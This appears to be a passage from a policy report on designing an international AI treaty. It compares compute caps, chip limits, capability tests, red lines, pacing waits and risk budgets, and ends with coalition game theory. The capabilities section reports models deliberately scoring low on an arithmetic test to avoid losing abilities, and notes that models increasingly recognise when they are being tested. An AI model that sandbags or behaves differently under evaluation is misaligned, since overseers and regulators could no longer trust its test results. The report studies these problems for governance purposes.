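A limit can apply to the machines instead of the training run. It might cap the number of AI chips in a country, or the speed of a data centre in FLOP/s. Ansari describes an American executive order of October 2023 that required cloud companies to report clusters above a set speed if the links between the chips were also fast, since training needs chips to exchange data constantly. A new president revoked the order in January 2025.

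A limit on chips covers small models and long reasoning, because both run on chips, but it also covers everything else that runs on them. A cap on Halvia's chips would restrict its customer-service software as much as its frontier research.

Hardware limits are also easy to game. When the United States restricted exports of fast AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed versions with slower links between chips that fell just under the limit. The United States banned those versions a year later, but DeepSeek had enough of them to train the model on which it built R1. A treaty that limits chip speed also has to state which number format it means, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. And a cap on the number of chips allows more computing power whenever manufacturers make a faster chip.

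### Measured capabilities

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability above which a developer must add safeguards or stop. It measures danger more directly than compute does. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the amount of compute used to train it hardly matters. The threshold will also mean the same thing in ten years.

In February 2025, the British AI Security Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, brought AI developers together with aviation and nuclear power specialists in Paris to discuss such limits. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, developers often set thresholds for the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. Governments can also test models for these abilities. But participants warned against using one standard of proof for all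 of them, because there is a long record of cybercrime but almost none of autonomous AI. Several also found it hard to translate a test score into a level of risk.

Much depends on how reliable the tests are. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can shift a model's score considerably, and that testers cannot foresee every dangerous ability. They quote the British institute's 2024 view that tests could not serve as a "certification" of safety. The evidence since then has been mixed at best. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research showed that several leading models would deliberately do badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead to the removal of their abilities. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that models increasingly recognise tests, which also suggests that the results may be unreliable.

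A treaty would give developers a reason to want low scores as well. Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that companies might run fewer tests of hacking ability if a bad result could halt their work.

Even an honest score can be ambiguous. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur grow a virus. Righetti proposes an experiment that would convince a sceptic, such as a randomised trial in which novices attempt the work with and without the model.

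The remaining question is who should bear the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted one of the treaties in the review, would make the developer show that it is safe. Westover thinks nobody currently knows how to do that, even in theory, for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If so, an honest regulator would have to refuse every such model. Westover expects a worse outcome, in which commercial pressure leads regulators to accept weak arguments and companies carry on as before with official approval.

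Westover also compares a capability threshold to a plan to brake only when the car gets near a cliff. A model that crosses the threshold already exists, so a spy can steal it. This is a serious problem for a treaty that relies on capability alone. Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level reduces the problem, but the regulator will then stop more harmless models.

### Red lines

A red line is a flat ban on an AI ability or use. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The organisers want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, auditable ways to verify them, and an independent body to oversee the system. Less than a month before the deadline,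 governments have not agreed on such a treaty.

The call itself contains no specific lines. The organisers give examples separately, such as bans on giving AI authority over nuclear launches, on AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, and on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation.

Critics reply that most of these limits are too vague to check. Existing models arguably give some help with weapons already, so it is unclear whether the world has crossed that line. Models get better at improving AI by small steps, and the example doesn't define when improvement becomes "significant". The critics say a ban with no trigger is only a general wish for regulation, and its signatories may turn out to have wanted quite different things.

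The organisers answer that the call would have failed if it had named specific lines, and that diplomats and a technical body should settle the wording. They also point out that many useful limits are arbitrary. A speed limit needs some number, even though nothing special happens to a driver at 50 kilometres an hour. That is a good answer to the complaint that no natural line exists, but it doesn't supply the number. OpenAI's safety framework comes closer to supplying one. One of its definitions of dangerous self-improvement is a leap between model generations in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), sustained for several months. An inspector with access to the company could check whether this had happened.

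Outsiders may be unable to check compliance with a limit even when it is precise. The ban on AI control of nuclear launches is about as clear as a rule can be, and the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle in 2024. But no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners read its launch software.

### The probability of catastrophe

If a treaty caps the yearly chance of catastrophe, the cap means the same thing whatever developers invent. People who favour such a limit often point to nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a goal that each reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of core damage, an accident in which the fuel overheats and may melt. (That is five times looser than the 1 in 50,000 that the TIME article gave as the accepted figure.)

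Engineers estimate this chance by tracing every chain of failures they can think of. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, both backup generators fail one time in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore power in time on one occasion in 10. The chance of this accident is

1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 200,000 a year.

They do the same for the other chains and add up the results. They can do this because people have tested generators, pumps and valves many thousands of times.

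Even so, the estimates may be too low. The world's power reactors have had at least five severe meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although Chernobyl's design would never have got an American licence. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators, so multiplying the probabilities of the two failures as if they were independent would have greatly underestimated the chance of losing both.

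AI developers have no failure record comparable to the one for generators. Their systems change every few months, and nobody has counted how often models that could escape control try to. Safeguards would not fail independently either, since a model capable of getting around one may well get around the next. Some participants in the OECD discussion objected that nuclear power was also new when people began setting thresholds for it. That is a good reason to start work on estimates now, but nuclear engineers could at least test the parts one at a time.

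The numbers in use for AI are mostly assumptions. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models what happens if companies move computing power from serving customers to safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the risk assumed at full speed. A regulator can't use the model to determine which starting figure is right. Even the lower one is 2,500 times the annual nuclear goal, though it covers a whole period of rapid progress. Anyone trying to enforce the monthly risk ceiling that Gan mentions among recent proposals would face the same problem. For now, a probability works better as a treaty's stated aim than as a binding limit.

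### The pace of development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that development. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, called the request vague, and it does leave open what to measure.

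*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the options into limits on resources such as compute, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and speed limits on progress itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a resource limit under which each company could use only a set share of its compute to make AI more capable, with the rest going to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year.

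A limit set as a share of a company's chips loosens as the company adds more. If a company doubles its chips every year, a 15% allowance quadruples in two years. Westover's suggestion of 10% of what companies spent at the end of 2026 avoids this. Both versions invite disputes about how to classify research, because much safety research also makes models more useful. A limit on computing may also slow progress less than its designers hope. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can do, but only if AI cannot speed up its own progress through better software alone. The letter's signatories are worried about AI speeding up its own progress in this way.

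Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, prefers a compulsory wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) added an outline for American legislation. Amodei still rejects a pause because he considers it infeasible and believes authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. Instead, a company that builds a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

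The 60- to 90-day wait is meant to slow a loop in which each model helps build a better one. Researchers keep using the older model during the wait, so the company does not lose all of that time. But if every model needs its predecessor's help, the wait allows only four to six generations a year, however fast the AI works. It therefore becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, whereas most limits on AI weaken.

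The most detailed objection is that the wait is too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are middle values from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants a pause. The forecasts also assume that the wait covers every small improvement, but under Amodei's wording a company could perhaps avoid it by building a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. Westover, also at the AI Futures Project, suggests a wait of six months.

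Outsiders can easily check a date, but to enforce a wait they also need to know which model a company's researchers are using. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a company could break almost any such rule on unmonitored computers, so auditors would have to verify how it uses all its computing. A wait therefore needs mostly the same inspections as a compute cap. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the two about equal and would ideally use both, since the cap slows progress immediately and the wait has more effect later.

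Other objections concern who decides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to the September essay, Karpf (2026) asked why the industry should regulate itself, especially under a plan from the company winning the race. Amodei's November version partly answers this by giving the decision to an agency. The proposals still had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Many Americans also fear that China would use any delay to catch up. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research. An international agreement that bound both countries would weaken the objection, but each would then need audits it could trust of the other's companies as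 well as its own.

### Conduct duties

Amodei's outline also includes duties of conduct. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit models to testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and give resident evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Lifland, who disagrees with much of the essay, supports all three duties.

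Such duties are popular partly because they limit so little. An inspector can easily confirm that an evaluator has a desk and a login, but it is harder to confirm that the evaluator would notice a dangerous model or could stop it. A company could also deliberately overwhelm a few outside evaluators with paperwork. The duties stay meaningful as AI changes if the treaty refers to the best tests available at the time instead of listing today's. They also produce the evidence that every other limit on this list depends on, so a treaty needs them even if it can't rely on them alone.

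### Letting compute trigger the tests

Several designs use compute to decide which models to scrutinize, and capability to decide what the developer must do. The EU's AI Act partly follows this approach: it presumes that a model above its compute threshold has "high impact capabilities", but the developer can try to show otherwise. *AI risk thresholds*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also combines a compute ceiling with a list of worrying abilities, such as helping to make biological agents or rewriting its own code. Experts would agree on the first version, as they have for radiation and food safety, and governments would revise it as the science improved.

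If Halvia had such a system, its company would declare any training run above the threshold. Testers would start with cheap written tests. Following Righetti's reasoning, if a model failed the biology questions and the testers were confident it was really trying, they could clear it, at least for biology. A model that answered the questions correctly would go on to a trial with novices. The result would determine whether the company could release the model freely, had to add safeguards and protect the weights, or had to stop.

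A compute threshold's errors do less harm when it triggers testing. If it catches a harmless model, the company loses some weeks to testing. Missing a dangerous small model would do far more harm, so a careful drafter would add other triggers. One could cover any model trained on a declared model's outputs, and another could cover any model that matches declared models on public tests.

A trial with novices can take months, and by then the company may have built the next model. The best argument for a compulsory wait may be that it would give testers that time. Such trials cannot show whether a model would escape human control, so a treaty aimed at that danger would still need a cap on compute or pace as a backstop.

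| Quantity | Tracks the danger? | Can outsiders observe it? | Hard to game? | Keeps its meaning? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute per model | Roughly, and less than it did | Fairly well for large runs | Partly; developers can split runs or copy larger models | No; needs frequent revision | Deciding which models to examine |
| Chip stocks or hardware speed | Weakly; most uses are harmless | Well for large sites | Partly; makers design chips just under the limit | Chip counts no, FLOP/s somewhat better | Limiting what a state could do in secret |
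| Measured capabilities | Well, where good tests exist | Only with access to the model | No; developers can avoid tests and models can underperform | The ability yes, the tests no | Deciding what a developer must do |
| Probability of catastrophe | Perfectly, if anyone could measure it | No | No; results depend on assumptions | Yes | Stating the treaty's aim |
| Share of computing spent on capability research | Fairly well | Only with audits | Partly; labels are disputable | Only if the cap is a fixed amount | Slowing progress at once |
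| Wait between model generations | Limits speed, not the level reached | Dates yes, internal use only with audits | Partly; many small steps may avoid it | Yes; tightens as progress speeds up | Giving testers time |
| Conduct duties | Indirectly | Yes | Partly; companies can comply in form only | Yes, if the standards are updated | Producing evidence for the other limits |

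## Set the level and its path over time

Halvia's cap of 10^25 FLOP was a round number chosen as an example. The caps proposed in real draft agreements differ by a factor of a thousand. Drafters also have to decide how the cap should change over time, because a fixed cap permits a more capable model every year.

### The numbers in the drafts

Most of the drafts set two thresholds. Nobody may train a model above the higher one. Between the two, a developer must report the training run, obtain a licence or let monitors in.

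Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and limit further training of older models to 10^23. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Many of those models' weights are public, so a treaty can stop people from greatly improving them but not from using them.

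*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same prohibition and begins regulation at 10^21. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan meant to last at least 20 years, raises the prohibition to 10^27. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also starts at 10^27. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 only as an example of a first ceiling, though Koopmanschap and Barten later listed it as a prohibition.

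| Draft or law | Prohibited above | Monitored, licensed or reported above | Limits on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of older models) | 10^22 FLOP | More than 16 H100s only at monitored sites |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^19 FLOP/s, licensed above 10^17 |
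| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^20 FLOP/s, reported above 10^18 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Not given | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
| EU AI Act | Nothing | 10^25 FLOP | None |

The same compute cap can be stricter or looser, depending on what counts towards the total. The appendix to *Keep the Future Human* counts data preparation, fine-tuning, and the compute behind any other model whose outputs were used in training. Under that rule, R1's compute would presumably count towards the totals for DeepSeek's small models, which would close one of the gaps in a simple training cap. Scher and colleagues count every operation in full, even if it uses 8-bit numbers, so a developer can't halve its total by switching to a lower-precision format.

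### Why the limits differ by a factor of a thousand

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, produced Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025. That run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would be a five-hundredth of that, and a cap of 10^27 FLOP would be twice as much.

No calculation settles which is right, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, explains why. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will shrink as compute grows. But they can't reliably translate those errors into an ability such as doing AI research, and the predictions assume that algorithms and data stay the same, when both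 are improving quickly.

The level of each cap mostly reflects what its author wants the cap to do. MIRI wants the world to stop while it is still fairly confident that nothing dangerous exists, so its cap starts well below the frontier, at a level that costs about a million dollars to reach, and MIRI accepts the loss of some useful models. Aguirre's cap is a backstop against runaway AI. It was higher than any trained system had reached when he proposed it, and he relies on liability and licensing to deal with models below it. *A Narrow Path* similarly relies on licences. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti heads, would also let regulators ban dangerous abilities in models below every threshold.

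States have accepted caps below their current levels before. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of MIRI's draft that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) each had to retire more than four thousand nuclear warheads. The comparison is limited because a model with public weights can't be scrapped the way a battleship can.

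One reader of MIRI's post warned that negotiators may find a limit of 10^24 FLOP extreme, because the EU's threshold is ten times higher and California's is a hundred times higher. Another worried that the limit may be too high. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, one H100 could perform that much computation in a little over a day, and no treaty could enforce a limit that low.

The choice between a cap of 10^24 and one of 10^27 depends largely on whether anyone can run a good licensing system for models between the two. The higher cap would add little if Westover is right that nobody can yet show a capable model to be safe, because few capable models would then deserve a licence. But if regulators can tell safe models from dangerous ones, the lower cap would give up large benefits without improving safety.

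### From FLOP to chips and days

Halvia's inspectors worked out how many operations its chips could do in a day. The same sum turned round gives the time that a training run takes:

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × rated operations per second × share of rated speed achieved × 86,400)

Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At full rated speed, sixteen of them perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, or 9.6 × 10^21 operations in a week, close to the monitoring threshold of 10^22. At a more realistic 40% of rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 in 29 days.

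| Total compute | 16 H100s at full speed | 10,000 H100s at 40% | 100,000 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 1,000 years | 4 years | 146 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,000 years | 8 years | 293 days |

The first column shows why Scher and colleagues leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s could exceed the 10^24 limit only by training for two years at a speed that real runs never reach.

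The arithmetic can also show which of a draft's limits binds first. *A Narrow Path* prohibits speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. If a developer had to train on a single cluster of that size, a year-long run at 40% utilization would reach only 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The speed limit would then constrain training much more than the headline cap of 10^27 FLOP.

### Dividing a risk budget

The parties could instead start from the chance of catastrophe that they are willing to accept, and divide it among developers. Suppose they tolerate 1 in 10,000 a year for the whole world, and ten developers each run an independent risk p. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

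1 − (1 − p)^10,

which for small p is about 10p. Each developer can therefore have 1 in 100,000. If a regulator allowed each of them 1 in 1,000, which sounds quite strict, the total would be about 1% a year and nearly 10% over a decade.

Adding up the developers' shares never understates the total risk, even if their failures are not independent. If all ten shared the same flaw and would fail together or not at all, the total would fall towards p. The budget fails if the individual estimates are wrong. For example, they might leave out the risk that one company's progress pushes another into skipping tests.

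New developers also pose a problem. If ten companies share the permitted risk and an eleventh arrives, either the ten give up some of their share, the newcomer waits, or the world accepts more risk. The ten will almost certainly argue for making the newcomer wait, because that lets them keep their shares.

Even a global limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is not very cautious. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that risk amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths a year. No developer could prove from its record that it was keeping to its share. By the statistical "rule of three", ruling out a risk above 1 in 100,000 a year with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 years without an accident. A risk budget is still useful for exposing limits that are much too loose. For example, an official who proposes a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each company should have to defend a global risk of 1% a year.

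### How a fixed cap loosens

Halvia's cap grew looser as algorithms improved, and the same calculation applies to any cap. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of C permits abilities that would need up to C × g^t today. To hold the permitted ability constant, the parties have to cut the cap to C ÷ g^t.

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months, which is close to the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume. After two years, or three halvings, a cap of 10^25 would permit what takes 8 × 10^25 today. Keeping the permitted ability constant would mean cutting the cap to 1.25 × 10^24.

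*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives a more recent estimate that is faster and much less certain. It finds that better algorithms contribute as much as multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 37. The calculation starts with the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time. The growth rate of that length, divided by its sensitivity to compute, is the compute growth that would have explained all the progress by itself. Subtracting actual compute growth leaves the contribution of better algorithms.

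| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed halves every | After two years, a 10^25 cap permits what today takes | Cap that holds ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (the example above) | 8 months | 8 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 3.5 times (central estimate) | 6.6 months | 1.3 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^23 |
| 1.9 times (low end) | 12.5 months | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 37 times (high end) | 2.3 months | 1.4 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^21 |

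At the high end, the parties would have to cut the cap to an amount that 16 H100s can reach in five days. The range is probably wide more because the data are thin than because of anything about algorithms, since the sensitivity to compute comes from only two families of models. But this doesn't justify assuming that the slow end is right, and MIRI also thinks that recent progress has been much faster than threefold a year.

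A single rate may not suit every threshold. An earlier study had credited algorithms with making training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing the main innovations from small models. Even after adding estimates for other innovations, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Much of the rest came from changes that improve efficiency more in larger runs. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one.

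Over the eleven years, these figures average out to a gain of about 2.5 times a year at large scale and at most 1.5 times at small scale. A monitoring threshold of 10^22 may therefore loosen more slowly than a prohibition at 10^25. A cap might also slow its own erosion, because some of these innovations help much only as training runs grow, and the cap would stop that growth. Treaty designers shouldn't count on this yet, because Gundlach and colleagues trained tiny models and studied only the initial training, whereas small models have since gained a lot by learning from large ones.

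Any starting compute cap will become outdated over a long enough period. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year for the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims to cover, an ability that now takes 10^27 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or five minutes on one H100. An extrapolation that far isn't reliable, but a plan for decades clearly needs something besides a compute cap. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit might not stay useful for very long and defends it mainly as a way to gain time.

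### Four paths for the number

A *freeze* is meant to hold ability where it is. Scher and colleagues come close to this by restricting research into better algorithms as well as compute. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list. If this works, the compute needed for a given ability stops falling and the cap can stay where it is. But governments have to police research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. A single discovery could also undo the freeze, since by one estimate the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. And if chips and unused ideas pile up during the freeze, lifting it all at once could produce the sudden jump that the parties wanted to avoid.

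A *fixed cap* is the easiest to understand and check. It stops growth in training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about five times a year, but algorithms can still improve. If algorithmic gains are about 3.5 times a year, a fixed cap removes somewhat more than half of the combined growth rate, so progress would slow a good deal but would not be held at any particular level.

A *scheduled reduction* divides the cap by a set factor each year. The schedule will be wrong, but probably less wrong than a fixed cap. Suppose the parties start at 10^25 and divide by three every year, while the true annual gain is somewhere between the factors of two and six that Bengio and colleagues report. After two years the cap is 1.1 × 10^24, which allows as much as a cap of between 4 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 would allow today. At worst, it is too strict by a factor of about two or too loose by a factor of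 about four. A fixed cap would be too loose by a factor of between four and 36.

Under a schedule, the cuts also continue when the parties disagree, unless they agree to stop them. But the cuts can't continue indefinitely, because lower caps are harder to enforce. A cap that starts at 10^25 and falls threefold a year reaches 10^22 in a little over six years, and well before then it covers sites that inspectors would struggle to find.

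An *indexed cap* follows measured ability instead of a forecast, so it needs a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* from 1,324 test scores covering 179 models and 38 tests. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty, and that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Because many models took several of the same tests, they can compare two models that have no test in common. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gain about 0.55 a year.

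The parties could pick a test score that no model may exceed and set the compute cap just below the least compute anyone has used to reach it. If that minimum fell from 2 × 10^25 FLOP last year to 5 × 10^24 this year, the cap would fall by a factor of four. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest recalibrating a threshold in a similar way, with a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

An index removes the need to guess the rate of progress, but it adjusts only after someone has trained a more efficient model. It also combines every ability into one number, so a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at virology would look harmless. Developers who want a high cap have a reason to hide their most efficient methods. Companies often do not disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI sometimes has to estimate it from test scores, and an index that used those estimates would be circular.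 Under a treaty, developers would have to declare the figures to someone who could check them.

The best arrangement is probably to lower the cap on a schedule and use an index to correct the schedule. The schedule keeps the cap falling while people argue about the data, and the index shows whether it is falling too slowly or too fast. There may also be good reasons to raise the cap. CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* proposes raising its 10^25 threshold once models above it prove safe, and lowering it as algorithms and hardware improve. The parties should keep those two adjustments separate so that a company can't use an ordinary safety test as a reason to skip that year's cut.

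### Who should be able to move it

Somebody must have the power to change the threshold faster than governments can ratify an amendment. The EU lets its Commission update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless a council approves it, and each council member, initially the United States and China, has a veto. In the version published with the book, the council has 15 members and decides by majority.

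These rules matter most when the council is divided. If Washington and Beijing each hold a veto, an objection from either returns a tightened cap to its old level on day 31. This protects each government against an agency it may not trust, and both might refuse to sign without it. But it also lets the less worried government end an emergency cut after 30 days.

A better rule would make the cap easier to lower than to raise. The technical body could lower it within limits the parties had agreed in advance, say by up to a factor of ten, and the lower number would stand until the parties voted to reverse it. Raising the cap would need the consent of all the major powers. Companies would supply data but have no vote.

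An agency with this power might become too cautious, since its importance depends on the danger, so each emergency cut should come with a date for reconsidering it. Miotti's 2023 draft has the opposite problem, because the agency would judge its own project. The agency may lift the cap if it finds compelling evidence that it can itself build human-level AI safely.

### Too low, or too late

A threshold that is too low covers people who pose no danger. At the speed used above, a single H100 reaches Miotti's 10^21 in under 12 days, so that draft could regulate a graduate student with one chip. MIRI chose 10^22 partly to keep hobbyists from breaking the rule by accident. Low thresholds also cover more models than a regulator might plan for. Epoch AI warns that at levels well below the frontier, such as 10^23, the true number of models could easily be four times its projections.

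Some large models are harmless too, and Scher and colleagues allow exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the pressure for exemptions will grow. A cap that falls threefold a year to keep up with the frontier would then fall faster than the compute needed for many small, harmless models, and would gradually restrict them.

The opposite mistake is to set a cap that systems exceed before it enters into force. When Aguirre proposed 10^27, no system had reached it, but by July 2025 Grok 4 had used half that amount. If the record grew fivefold a year, it would pass 10^27 about five months later. Nobody has announced such a run, but this is weak evidence because companies keep these figures secret. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025)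 asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 before June 2027.

The much stricter cap of 10^24 FLOP is loosening as well. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect after one to two years, but one year has passed and no one has signed it. If training efficiency triples each year, 10^24 FLOP can now achieve what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP when Scher and colleagues published their draft. Training DeepSeek-V3, the near-frontier model they deliberately set the cap below, took that much compute.

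Drafters can keep a slow negotiation from producing a looser limit by tying the number to a past date. The treaty could set the cap at 10^24 as of November 2025 and divide it by three for every year until entry into force. The adjusted cap still couldn't undo the large models that companies trained during the negotiations.

Setting the cap too high is harder to undo than setting it too low. If the cap is too low, the parties lose a year of useful models but can raise it the next year. If it is too high and somebody trains a dangerous model and publishes the weights, lowering the cap later cannot undo the release. This is a strong reason to start low, but only as low as the leading AI powers will accept, because the cap won't protect anyone if they refuse to join.

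## Decide which states must join and what they gain

A government will refuse to join an agreement if it expects to do better outside. Economists have studied this problem in environmental treaties since the early 1990s and have usually found that treaties requiring a lot of their members attract few countries.

### Why coalitions stay small

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, works out how many states will stay in a treaty that nobody can force them to join. In an example with ten identical states, a state that restrains itself loses c, and every state, including itself, gains b. Because b is smaller than c, no state restrains itself alone. But treaty members decide together, and restraint is worthwhile for k members once k × b is at least c. The coalition settles at the smallest k that meets this condition.

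Let b = 1 and c = 3.5. Three members would each give up 3.5 for a benefit of 3, so they would not act. Four members would each get 4 and give up 3.5, for a net gain of 0.5. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop acting and the leaver would lose its 0.5. No outsider wants to join either, because it already gets 4 without giving anything up and would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a fifth member.

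So four states hold back and six carry on as before. Together the ten gain 26, compared with 65 if all of them had joined, and the four that do the work get only 2 of the 26. Changing the cost gives an odd pattern:

| Cost of restraint (b = 1) | Members | Total gain achieved | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

All ten states join only when the burden of restraint is nearly as large as its benefit. When the burden is small, two states are enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the other eight leave it to them. Barrett concludes that states cooperate least when cooperation would bring the largest gains.

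Tougher penalties for cheating don't solve this. In the basic model, the worst punishment members can credibly threaten for cheating is to stop restraining themselves, which they would also do if the cheating state left. If that threat is enough to keep states in the treaty, it is also enough to deter them from cheating. A harsher threat, such as ending the treaty forever after one violation, is hard to believe because all the members would be better off restarting the treaty.

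The size of coalition that can hold together depends on a model's assumptions. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) drops the specific cost formulas used in earlier models and identifies conditions under which large coalitions can hold together. Still, a drafter should assume that states will be tempted to stay out unless the treaty changes what they get.

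### Asking for less

In Barrett's model a state either restrains itself or doesn't, while in Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) it chooses how much to do. Under a fully negotiated treaty, members take account of the benefit to all the others, so each contributes more as the treaty gains members. With the simplest numbers, each unit a member contributes is worth 1 to every other member, and contributing x units costs the contributor x²/2. Each of m members then contributes m − 1 units.

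With three members, each contributes 2 units and gains 2. A member that left would also gain 2, so it has no reason to leave. With four members, each would contribute 3 units and gain 4.5, but one that left would gain 6 from the others' contributions, so the treaty doesn't grow beyond three members.

Under pledge and review, Harstad expects each state to give the others' interests some weight, w, but less than its own. The largest stable membership is then 1 + 2/w. If w is a quarter, nine states join. Each contributes a quarter of 8, or 2 units, the same as in the three-member treaty, so the total rises from 6 units to 18. More states join because pledge and review asks less of each state at any given membership size.

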